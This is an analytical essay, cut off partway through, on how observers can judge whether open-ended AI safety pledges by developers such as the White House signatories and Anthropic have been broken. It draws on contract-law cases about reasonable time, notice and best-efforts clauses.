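# Open-ended AI safety pledges: when does a promise without a deadline or target count as broken?

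## What open-ended safety pledges promise and what they leave out

An open-ended AI safety pledge is a public commitment by an AI developer that lacks a due date, a measurable target, or both. Companies building advanced AI have made many of these pledges since 2023, some jointly with governments. Most are not contracts, so courts will rarely decide whether a company kept its word. Journalists, researchers, employees and officials have to judge instead, with little evidence beyond the pledge's wording and what the company did afterwards.

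Three pledges from 2023 illustrate the range. In July, seven companies agreed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and to "develop robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems for audio or visual content". (Provenance data records where a file came from, and a watermark is a signal hidden in an image or recording.) Two months later Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk from its systems. In it the company wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". ASLs, or AI Safety Levels, are numbered tiers of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. At the time, Anthropic placed its current model at ASL-2 and had written out the requirements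 for ASL-3 but not ASL-4.

### The White House commitments

The research and provenance pledges are among eight that the Biden administration secured from AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory a year after the first seven (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

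Four of the eight commitments cover attacking one's own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The other four cover provenance tools, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The administration was open about the commitments' limits, describing them in July as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and in September as a bridge to government action. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine took a similar view in *White House Announces Voluntary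 AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), writing that binding rules would take time and that the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

In the text's only clause about time, the companies "intend" the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause gives no deadline for carrying out the pledges, and even their end point is unclear. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* reported that the agreement would expire once Congress passed AI laws, but the clause doesn't mention Congress or any other legislature, and a company could try to argue that a European or Californian law had already ended its obligations.

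The White House's 2023 AI commitments formally outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which ended with the change of administration. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments, but it is harder to tell whether each company still considers itself bound. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* relayed a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its site. Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. His statement is better evidence than the deletion, since a company can remove text from a web page without withdrawing a promise. Still, when Anthropic updated its page on voluntary commitments in July 2026, the entry on identifying AI-generated content listed a G7 code of conduct and a business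 pledge made in Seoul as the related commitments, but not the White House text.

### Five parts of a pledge

To check a promise, an observer needs to know who will act, what they will do, how much of it, by when, and who judges the result. The three pledges compare as follows.

| Part | Research on societal risks | Provenance tools | Defining ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each signatory | Each signatory | Anthropic |
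| What is done | Stated very broadly | Stated in some detail | Stated, in more than one version |
| How much | **Omitted** | **Omitted** ("robust", with no test) | **Omitted** (no test of an adequate definition) |
| By when | **Omitted** | **Omitted** | An event instead of a date |
| Who judges | **Omitted** | **Omitted** | Anthropic's own officer and board; no outsider |

The research pledge is the vaguest, and Wang and colleagues, who had to turn the pledges into a scoring sheet, single it out as the clearest example of the problem. In it, the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Elsewhere in the list they name some research topics, such as making models robust against misuse and understanding how models reach decisions, but they never specify an amount. "Protecting children" could mean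 blocking the generation of child abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do a great deal of one and nothing of the other.

The provenance pledge looks much firmer. The companies agreed to build a tool for checking whether a file came from their system, and to include an identifier of the service or model in the watermark or provenance data. They excluded content that is easy to recognise as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants. The pledge also omits text, as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, although the announcement referred broadly to helping users know when content is AI-generated.

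The duty to mark content in the White House pledge covers systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", but the pledge sets no date for developing the watermarking system. Read literally, the duty never applies to a company that doesn't finish its watermark. The White House surely didn't mean this, but an observer who wants to allege a breach has to argue from the pledge's purpose and can't rely on its wording alone.

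Anthropic's pledge has a due point, but an ambiguous one. The company promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". A page later, it promised to define ASL-4 *evaluations* "before we first train ASL-3 models", which it explained as before continuing to train a model that has triggered the ASL-3 tests. Writing tests for a level is a smaller job than defining the level with all its safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic also explained that "ASL-3" primarily means a set of safety measures and is only colloquially a label for models. So "reach ASL-3" might refer to the day a model shows the dangerous capabilities or the day the company activates the matching safeguards, which could be different days.

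The White House list includes almost nothing about who judges whether companies have kept their commitments. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in July 2023 that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds the same gap across voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories, with no forum to which the laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

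In practice, companies have judged for themselves whether they have kept their pledges. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they took the commitment to require sharing more than a company tells the general public, and there is no third party to whom either side can appeal.

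Anthropic did name someone to judge whether it meets its commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Officer reports on implementation to the board every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and also to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. This is better than naming no one, but the board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, so it can respond to a missed commitment by rewriting the requirement. The company did promise to publish any change before acting on it, so outsiders can at least see when a requirement is rewritten.

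### Input, outcome and trigger pledges

The same omission does different damage depending on what kind of thing a company promised.

An **input pledge** is a promise to devote resources, such as money, staff or computing power, regardless of the results. The research commitment is one. An input pledge most needs an amount, because without one any spending arguably satisfies it, and the only clear breach is to spend nothing. The companies promised to "prioritize" research, which implies ranking it above something else, but they never specified what. Adding a date would not help, because "prioritize research by 2025" is as hard to check as "prioritize research". If a pledge has an amount but no date, the company can always plan to spend it later. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power is an input pledge with an amount, so disputes about it concern what the 20% referred to and when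 it was owed.

An **outcome pledge** promises that a stated result will exist. The date matters most for this kind of pledge. Without a deadline, a company with no watermark two years after promising one can truthfully say it is still working on it, and can keep saying so for as long as it does any work. The pledge also needs a success criterion, meaning a stated test of whether the company has met it. It is unclear, for example, whether a watermark that anyone can strip out by cropping the image counts as a "robust" mechanism, because the signatories set no threshold. Reviewers have had to invent their own.

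A **trigger pledge**, such as Anthropic's ASL-4 promise, falls due when a specified event happens rather than on a set date. This form suits a field in which people can roughly describe a danger but nobody can forecast the year it will arrive. It fails when the event is ambiguous, or when the company that made the promise also decides whether the event has occurred. Anthropic runs the tests that detect ASL-3 capabilities. It promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort adjusted for better methods) and also every three months, which makes it harder to miss the trigger by not testing. It also said it would pause training if a model came close to a level before the company had finished defining that level and its containment measures. Without an outside check, though, a company under pressure can avoid a breach by finding that the trigger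 has not quite happened yet or by producing a thin definition on time.

### Why companies and governments write pledges this way

Some of the vagueness honestly reflects the state of the science, since a confident date for something nobody knows how to do would not be worth much. Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, but noted that its higher levels deal with systems nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist. The company said that definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time" and that meeting the higher levels might take research breakthroughs. The White House text likewise describes the testing of models as an open area of scientific inquiry.

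Legal caution probably explains some of it too. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which the September 2023 signatories accepted, is close to the July text but adds qualifications. Companies are now to carry out red-teaming and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to attend to listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In July, commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier. In September, they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which is a wider scope for a company that trails the leaders. So some edits adapted the promise to a more varied group of firms rather than loosening it.

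Rival companies also have difficulty agreeing on a shared text. Meta was releasing some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the other July signatories were reluctant to do so. Ee and O'Brien found no consensus in the text on how a company should decide whether to release its model weights. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the vagueness could reflect what the companies were willing to agree to. Anthropic's policy is consistent with the idea that bargaining among competitors removes detail, though one example can't settle the matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the protocols as ones the company was "unilaterally adopting", and they are far more specific than anything in the joint list.

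However, a company could sign a vague pledge and change nothing. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the July signatories would already be red-teaming their models before release, and that the commitment didn't specify what the testing would look like or who would do it. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Wang and colleagues also identify a harm to the public, which may believe that a signatory is taking significant action when it is not.

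The charitable and the suspicious explanations can both be true, but they account for different omissions. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason not to promise a reliable watermark by a set date, but a poor one for leaving out how much money or staff a company will devote to research, because a company controls its budget regardless of the results. Uncertainty also doesn't explain the lack of a date for reporting progress. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that commitments can stay flexible about methods and still specify a goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. Rivalry is a better excuse for omitting an amount, since sixteen firms of very different sizes could hardly promise the same sum, though each could have published its own.

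### A pledge with no day in it

A more recent case shows how a deadline makes a pledge easier to judge. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". It called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 3 December, the government's task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, though the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). On 1 January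 2027, anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and any company that has not will have missed its deadline, though people may still disagree about whether the auditors are any good.

The 2023 pledges set no deadline, which makes it hard to say when a company has broken one. Suppose a company signed in July 2023 and then did no research on societal risks. Nobody would have accused it of breaking its pledge the day after the ceremony, but almost everybody would after ten years of inactivity. At some point in between, the company would have gone from not having started to having failed, and the pledge's wording doesn't help an observer find that point.

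## When a promise without a date falls due: reasonable time in contract law

Judges in commercial disputes often have to decide when an undated promise falls due, because businesses agree on a job and forget to agree on a date. Most AI pledges are not contracts, so these rules don't bind the companies. The reasoning is still useful, since courts have been working out when somebody has broken an undated promise for well over a century.

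A contract normally requires a bargain, in which each side gives or promises something in exchange for what the other offers. The White House commitments don't fit this pattern, because the text contains no promise from the government to the companies and names nobody to whom the companies owe performance. The White House also called the commitments voluntary. Under section 21 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body, people can form a contract without meaning to be legally bound, but showing that they want no legal effect may prevent one. Open Casebook's *Formation* reproduces the section. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is even further from a contract, because the company published it on its own initiative and nobody had to accept it.

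The law still has some bearing on the pledges. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, though a member of the public would struggle to show such a loss. Four days after the July 2023 signing, lawyers argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could enforce the commitments. An official who used that argument would still have to decide whether a company was late.

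### Filling in a missing date

When the parties to a contract set no date, courts require performance within a reasonable time. For sales of goods in the United States, the rule is section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states have enacted with small variations. The New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* applies it to delivery "or any other action under a contract". For contracts in general, section 204 of the Restatement allows a court to supply a reasonable term when the parties omitted an essential one. The New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance*, also part of the UCC, becomes important when a promisee starts to doubt that the other party will perform.

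*Murr v. Midland National Life Ins. Co* (Justia, 2014) shows how section 204 works. An annuity contract set no interest rate for when the insurer had stopped offering new certificates, and the appeals court agreed that the trial court could supply a reasonable term. Judges were once less willing to do this. Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, traces the change to a disagreement between two scholars. Samuel Williston held that parties who left a price for later agreement had no legal obligation. Arthur Corbin, whose approach largely won, wanted courts to fill such gaps with reasonable market terms if the parties had meant to make a deal.

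English law reaches the same result by statute. Under section 29 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a seller who has to send goods must do so within a reasonable time if the contract fixes none, although consumer sales now have their own rules. Section 14 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 extends the duty to businesses that supply services, which is closer to what an AI company does when it promises research. Under both Acts, what counts as reasonable is a question of fact, so a judge considers the particular job instead of applying a standard number of months.

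The reasonable-time rule applies only when the parties said nothing about time. *Contracts of Sale* (1973) explains that if they used a phrase such as "as soon as possible", the court has to work out what they meant by it. Similarly, an AI company that promises a tool "soon" has told people something about timing, and observers should hold it to that.

The reasonable-time rule also fits one-off tasks better than continuing ones. A company that promises to publish a document can publish it late, but a promise to "prioritize research" applies continuously from the first day. Under section 2-309, a contract for repeated performances with no end date lasts for a reasonable time, and either side may end it with reasonable notice. By analogy, a company could withdraw from an open-ended research pledge but would have to tell people.

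### What makes a time reasonable

The leading English case is *Hick v Raymond and Reid*, which reached the House of Lords in 1893. A dockers' strike in London had delayed the unloading of a grain cargo, and the shipping documents gave no date for unloading. The shipowner argued that the cargo's recipients should pay for any time beyond what unloading takes in ordinary circumstances. Lord Herschell disagreed, saying that there is "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract". He reasoned that ordinary circumstances vary with the port, the season and the weather, so the only sound test was the circumstances that actually existed. The recipients owed nothing for the delay because they had unloaded as fast as the strike allowed.

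Lord Herschell added the condition that the promisor must not have caused or contributed to the circumstances behind the delay. Lord Watson similarly excused long delays from causes outside the promisor's control, as long as the promisor had not been negligent or unreasonable. This condition matters more for an AI company than it did for the grain merchants. A company waiting for a government laboratory to review its work is like a merchant delayed by a strike, but one that is late because it moved its safety researchers to a product launch has caused the delay itself.

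A software dispute comes closer to the work AI companies do. In July 2000 Astea contracted to install a service-management package at the call centre of Time, a computer maker. The planned start date slipped from September to November, and in March 2001 the system still wasn't running. Time refused to pay. In *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd*, Judge Richard Seymour listed what a court should consider, with hindsight, when deciding whether a reasonable time has passed:

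- any estimate the promisor gave, whether it overran, and why;
- whether the other party had to take part in the work or be ready to receive it;
- whether the promisor needed help from third parties;
- what actually caused the delay.

Astea won. According to Pinsent Masons' *Astea (UK) Limited v Timegroup Limited*, the judge gave weight to two facts: Time's other new systems weren't ready until the end of October, and Astea's staff had been willing and helpful during testing. Time had to prove that the work had taken too long, but it called no expert on how long such work should take. It compared Astea's original estimate with the staff Astea had assigned, which the judge found insufficient. A critic who points out that an AI company has overrun its own forecast makes much the same argument, and would also need evidence of how long the job should have taken.

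Promisors sometimes lose these cases. HK Legal's *Barkby Real Estate Developments Ltd v Cornerstone Telecommunications Infrastructure Ltd* (2022) describes a property developer who had no formal written contract with a telecoms firm and no agreed completion date. The court found a binding agreement, implied a duty to finish within a reasonable time, and held the firm responsible for a five-month delay. The developer recovered most of its extra finance costs.

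### How a promisee can set a deadline

Someone waiting on an undated promise can set a deadline by giving reasonable notice, without waiting for a judge to work out the date. In *Charles Rickards Ltd v Oppenheim* (1950), a customer ordered a body for a Rolls-Royce chassis by a fixed date. When the builder missed it, the customer let the date go but kept pressing for delivery. He then gave notice that he would cancel unless he had the car within four weeks. The builder missed that deadline too, and the Court of Appeal upheld the cancellation. Unlike most AI pledges, this contract began with a date, but the customer had given that date up and used reasonable notice to set a new one.

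American law comes close to requiring notice. Under the official comment to section 2-309, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with its code, good faith requires a party to give reasonable notification before treating a contract as breached because a reasonable time has run out. If both sides let that time pass in silence, their conduct may extend it. A party who proposes a deadline doesn't have to guess what a court would later think reasonable. The other side must respond or be treated as having accepted the deadline.

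Under UCC section 2-609, as published by the New York State Senate, a party with reasonable grounds to doubt that the other will perform may also send a written demand for adequate assurance. Meanwhile, it may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable. In the Maine Legislature's version, failure to provide the assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, counts as repudiation, meaning a refusal to perform.

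It is less clear who could send such a letter to an AI company. The US government is the natural sender for the White House commitments, since it asked for them. The current administration has agreed deadlines with AI companies, but those deadlines are for its own 2026 accord. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* reports that the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul, so those governments are plausible senders for that agreement. Anthropic's scaling policy has no outside recipient. The nearest candidate is probably the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already receives reports on the policy. Large customers could also ask, and unlike the general public they have business to withhold.

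Journalists and watchdog groups can write to a company too, but they can't impose a deadline if it has promised them nothing, and its silence wouldn't count as agreeing to the date. Their letters would still make it harder for the company to claim later that nobody had been waiting. Pinsent Masons advises customers of late software suppliers to name a date and explain why it is necessary and reasonable, and a watchdog could do the same.

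A company has only a weak argument that years of public silence have extended its time to keep a pledge to the public. Silence can suggest agreement to a delay when both parties know about the contract and can object, but most people whom an AI pledge protects have never heard of it.

### Promises too vague to break

A court can fill a gap in a promise only if the other terms give it a basis for doing so. Section 33 of the Restatement, which appears in Davis (2017), *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, requires terms certain enough to show whether a breach has occurred and what remedy would be appropriate. A missing date rarely defeats a contract on this ground, as LawShelf notes, but a missing amount is more likely to.

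CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?* includes the 1916 New York case Varney v. Ditmars, in which an architect promised a draftsman a "fair share of my profits" for helping clear a backlog of jobs. The court refused to enforce the promise because a fair share could be anything from a nominal sum to a substantial part, and left it to "rest for performance upon the honor and good faith of the parties". The judges distinguished this from a sale at a "fair" price, since witnesses can testify to the market price of goods.

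The White House research pledge has the same defect. There is no standard amount that a company spends when it prioritises safety research, so a judge would have no basis for calculating how much the pledge requires. If companies routinely published what they spend, a rough standard might emerge, and the pledge would become easier to enforce without anyone rewriting it.

A missing success criterion can also make a promise unenforceable. In a decision from the Caselaw Access Project, an Illinois court declined to enforce an agreement to publish a collection of stories because the parties had not settled how long the book should be, what it should contain or who would decide. An AI company's promise of a "robust" watermark leaves similar questions open.

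Some promises, which lawyers call illusory, fail because the promisor hasn't committed to anything. In Dwyer v. Graham, another Illinois decision from the Caselaw Access Project, the buyers of a cement business could rent the plant for "as long as desired". The court found no real promise on their part, citing a comment to section 77 of the Restatement under which words that leave performance entirely optional are not a promise. But according to Chest of Books' *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a promise is illusory only when the promisor's option is unlimited. If the promisor can choose among several performances, damages depend on the least valuable one.

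The White House pledge to develop "provenance and/or watermarking systems" gives companies a limited choice, so a company that builds one and skips the other hasn't broken it. By contrast, a pledge to fund safety research "as we see fit" would be illusory.

Observers of AI companies can nevertheless judge promises that are too vague for a court to enforce. Judges need enough detail to award a remedy, but a journalist only has to decide whether the company broke its word. A company that promised research and did none would plainly have broken it.

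### An undated pledge at 6, 18 and 36 months

Suppose that in January 2027 an invented company, Larkfield AI, pledges to publish its method for testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company gives no deadline, but its head of safety tells a reporter that the work should take about a year. Six people are working on it.

In July 2027 Larkfield has published nothing. It would almost certainly be too early to call this a breach, because the estimated time hasn't run out and the team needs time to develop the method, test it and remove details that might help an attacker. The answer would change if Larkfield had already been using a finished method in January, because only editing and security review would then remain, and six months would start to look slow for that.

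By July 2028 the company is six months past its estimate. The Astea decision suggests considering the reason for the delay before calling it a breach. Larkfield has a good excuse if the method is complete and a government laboratory is still checking whether publication is safe, but not if the company moved four of the six researchers to a product team. A government to which Larkfield had made the pledge might also have written in March to propose publication by the end of June. If Larkfield didn't reply, its silence would count as acceptance under the UCC comment, and it would be in breach. Without facts like these, 18 months is long enough to raise the question of breach but too short to settle it.

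By January 2030 the case for breach is strong, because Larkfield has taken three times as long as it predicted. To answer it, Larkfield would need to show that a specific obstacle outside its control had lasted for most of that time and that its staff had kept working. Regular drafts and revised dates would help, but a general statement that the research is difficult would not, because the company knew that when it made the promise.

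An observer has reason to depart from the court's rule on proof here. Time had worked alongside Astea and could have hired an expert, whereas outsiders can't see Larkfield's staffing records or internal drafts. Once a plausible period has passed, it seems fair for an observer to expect Larkfield to explain the delay, and to draw an unfavourable conclusion if it won't.

### Fast progress and hard research

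Critics of AI companies can argue that three years is far too long. New models replace old ones within months, so a delay that would be acceptable in construction could leave several generations of AI systems without the promised safeguard. Companies can reply that safety research is uncertain and that rushing it would produce poor work. Both arguments have some basis in UCC section 1-205, which says that a reasonable time depends on the "nature, purpose, and circumstances" of the action (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 1-205*).

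The strength of the speed argument depends on the pledge's purpose. It is strong when a pledge protects against particular models, because a testing method published after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it. It is much weaker for general research on, say, privacy. A critic would also have to show separately that the promised safety work has become quicker, because rapid progress in what models can do doesn't establish that.

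Courts take seriously the argument that the work itself is difficult. CMS's *Clarification on what constitutes 'Reasonable time' for performance* observes that large software projects run into many unforeseen problems, which makes time limits hard to set. But an AI company chooses how often to release more capable models, whereas a dockers' strike is outside the delayed party's control. If those releases keep changing what its safety team has to test, the company has contributed to its own delay. It may answer that rivals force the pace, which is partly true, but it still decides whether to match them.

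Sometimes the research can't finish before the model it concerns is released, so no date is both achievable and useful. *Hick v Raymond and Reid* then favours the promisor, because the Lords excused the whole delay even though the shipowner bore the cost. A company that wanted to protect the public would have to promise something else, such as holding back the model until the testing method exists. At the least, it could announce before the release that the method will be late, which fits the UCC comment's preference for notice over surprise.

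## How hard a promisor must try: best-efforts clauses

In many contracts, a party promises to try to achieve a result but doesn't guarantee it. A distributor agrees to use its best efforts to sell a product, or a drug company agrees to make reasonable efforts to get a treatment approved. Failure alone doesn't break such a promise, so a court has to decide how hard the promisor should have tried. Anyone who accuses an AI company of neglecting its pledge to do safety research has to answer the same question.

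### Where the duty to try comes from

Courts sometimes find a duty to try even when the contract doesn't mention one. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements on other companies' products, and the two were to split the profits. She then endorsed products without him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything. New York's highest court ruled for Wood in 1917. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Wood had implicitly promised reasonable efforts, since she would have earned nothing from the deal unless he worked. As Schwartz and Lattimore explain in *So You Received a Big Check* (2024), the contract would have failed without that implied duty, because only one side would have owed anything.

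This applies only partly to AI pledges. Lady Duff-Gordon had given up the right to use another agent and depended entirely on Wood, whereas the public gave the AI companies nothing in return for their pledges. But an observer can still apply Cardozo's assumption that someone who makes a serious promise intends to do some work.

Contracts use phrases such as "best efforts", "reasonable efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts" for this duty, and some lawyers rank them by strictness. Adams (2019), who writes on contract drafting, argues that the ranking makes no sense. In many jurisdictions "best efforts" requires only what is reasonable given the promisor's capabilities, according to Corporate Counsel's *Drafting a Better Best Efforts Clause* (2013). That is still more than good faith. Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours*, citing a leading treatise, distinguishes good faith, which concerns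 honesty and fairness, from best efforts, which concerns diligence. A company could therefore fail to meet a best-efforts standard even if it sincerely believed it was doing enough.

### How far a company may favour its own profits

In 1972 the Falstaff Brewing Corporation bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel sold over six years. It promised to use its best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales". The brands lost money, and by 1975 Falstaff was struggling to meet its payroll. A new controlling owner, Paul Kalmanovitz, then cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed four of Falstaff's six retail distribution centres. Falstaff recovered and made $8.7 million in 1976. By then Ballantine's sales had fallen 46% from their 1974 level, while those of brewers outside the top 15 had fallen 13%.

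The sellers' trustee sued and won. On appeal, Judge Friendly held in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979) that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine but couldn't pursue profit without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales. Falstaff could let its own brands shrink if that made more money, but it had given up that freedom for Ballantine because the royalty was part of the price. It therefore had to treat Ballantine at least as well as its own brands, and the promise could require more.

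Friendly also eased the trustee's burden of proof. The trustee only had to show that Falstaff "simply didn't care" about the brand's volume, and didn't have to identify the steps that would have saved Ballantine. Falstaff then had to prove that there was nothing significant it could have done without financial disaster. Falstaff had passed up another company's offer to distribute Ballantine in New York City, and had chosen a distributor there that owned a competing brand.

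By this reasoning, an AI company could cut its promised safety research to avoid insolvency. A profitable company could not justify the cut just by saying the money would earn more elsewhere, since that is nearly always true of money spent on safety research.

### Promises with no measure of effort

Some courts refuse to enforce a best-efforts clause that gives them nothing to measure effort against. In 1976 Don Pendleton, who wrote the Executioner thrillers, agreed with Pinnacle Books that they would use their best efforts to settle terms for more books. Pendleton negotiated with Pinnacle for over a year, then signed with Harlequin, and Pinnacle sued Harlequin for interfering with the contract. Judge Duffy ruled in *Pinnacle Books, Inc. v. Harlequin Enterprises Ltd* (1981) that an enforceable clause needs "a clear set of guidelines", which this one lacked. He accepted that a court can infer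 a standard when the parties are working towards a specific goal, such as the high volume of sales in the Falstaff case. But nobody in a negotiation has to make or accept a particular offer, so he couldn't tell whether either side had done its best.

Other courts disagree about how much guidance is necessary. Duffy rejected a 1979 decision from his own court that had enforced a promise to negotiate with best efforts, though he thought the deal in that case might have been more specific. Illinois courts are stricter than Duffy and treat a promise of best efforts as too vague to enforce, according to Corporate Counsel. By contrast, a 1997 Florida decision cited by Park in the University of Chicago Law Review let the jury decide the effect of a best-efforts clause in a lease.

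When a contract doesn't define commercially reasonable efforts, Delaware courts require the promisor to "take all reasonable steps" towards the outcome, as Vice Chancellor Zurn explained in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2024). The rule comes from 2017 and 2018 decisions about promises to help complete a merger. Completing a merger is a definite goal, so Duffy might have enforced those promises too.

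### Uncertain effort and uncertain aims

The English courts drew a distinction that helps explain this disagreement. In 2005 Blackpool Airport signed a 15-year agreement with the airline Jet2.com and promised its best endeavours (the English term for best efforts) to promote the airline's low-cost services. For four years, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2012), Jet2 operated flights outside the airport's normal hours with the airport's cooperation. The airport then refused to stay open for them because it was losing money. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the airport had to open for these flights because the airline's business depended on them, and that the cost did not excuse it from doing so (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012)).

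The airport had argued that the promise was too vague to bind it. According to Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours*, the court answered that judges should usually enforce such a promise. They should decline only if its aim is too vague to be a legal obligation, or if the parties have given no criteria for assessing the endeavours. It is often hard to define in advance how much effort a promise requires, but judges can work that out from the facts, though only if they know what the effort was supposed to achieve. One of the three judges, Lord Justice Lewison, dissented because he thought that promoting an airline's services was too uncertain an aim.

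The majority did limit the airport's losses. Leasing Life reports that the airport would not have to keep paying to promote Jet2's business if it became clear that Jet2 could never run low-cost flights from Blackpool profitably.

An English court would probably enforce a contractual promise of best efforts to build a watermark that survives cropping, because the aim is definite even though the level of effort is not. "Safety research" is a less definite aim, since it covers such different kinds of work. But the aim in the Jet2 case, promoting an airline, was broad too, and the majority could still recognise that the airport clearly failed to pursue it by refusing the airline's planes. A developer that promised best efforts on safety research and then ended all its safety work would fail just as clearly.

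### Promises to develop drugs and devices

The closest analogy to a safety-research pledge comes from company takeovers. When a large company buys a small developer of drugs or medical devices, it often pays part of the price, called an earnout, only if the product later reaches milestones such as regulatory approval. The sellers no longer control the research, and the buyer may come to prefer other projects. Nobody can promise that a drug will work, so the sellers ask the buyer to promise commercially reasonable efforts instead. AI companies likewise can't promise that safety research will succeed, and they may come to prefer other projects.

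The sellers and the buyer have to agree on how to measure those efforts. Troutman Pepper's *Chancery Addresses "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" Clauses* (2024) distinguishes inward-looking clauses, which compare the buyer's efforts with its own usual practice, from outward-looking clauses, which compare them with what similar companies do. Three disputes in Delaware, whose law governs many American takeovers, show how the choice of measure affects the result.

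**Himawan v. Cephalon.** In 2010 Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics, which was developing an antibody for two conditions. It paid $250 million upfront (Morris James, *Chancery Determines Pharmaceutical Company Complied with Merger Agreement's Requirement*) and agreed to pay up to $400 million more in milestone payments (Cadwalader, *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" in Earn-Out Provisions*). Cephalon and its successor later stopped developing the antibody for one of the conditions, and the sellers sued.

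The contract called for the efforts of a company with substantially the same resources and expertise, "with due regard to the nature of efforts and cost required". This was an outward-looking test, but it put the imagined company in the buyer's situation. The judge first considered comparing Cephalon with real companies, but found after trial that none had operated under the same conditions, so he asked whether a reasonable company in those circumstances would have continued (Gibson Dunn, 2024). Such a company could consider the costs, the risks, the milestone payments themselves and other uses for its money. He found no breach in April 2024, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed in a short order that adopted his reasons.

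**Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion.** Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million, plus up to $800 million tied to eight milestones in developing an antibody for rare autoimmune diseases. For seven years it had to use the efforts "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope", but it didn't have to do anything contrary to prudent business judgment. When the sellers first sued, Alexion argued that it still had five years to reach the milestones. According to *Earnouts* (2021), the court answered that commercially reasonable efforts must be persistent. By that reasoning, a company that makes an open-ended pledge can't defend years of inactivity by pointing out that it has time left.

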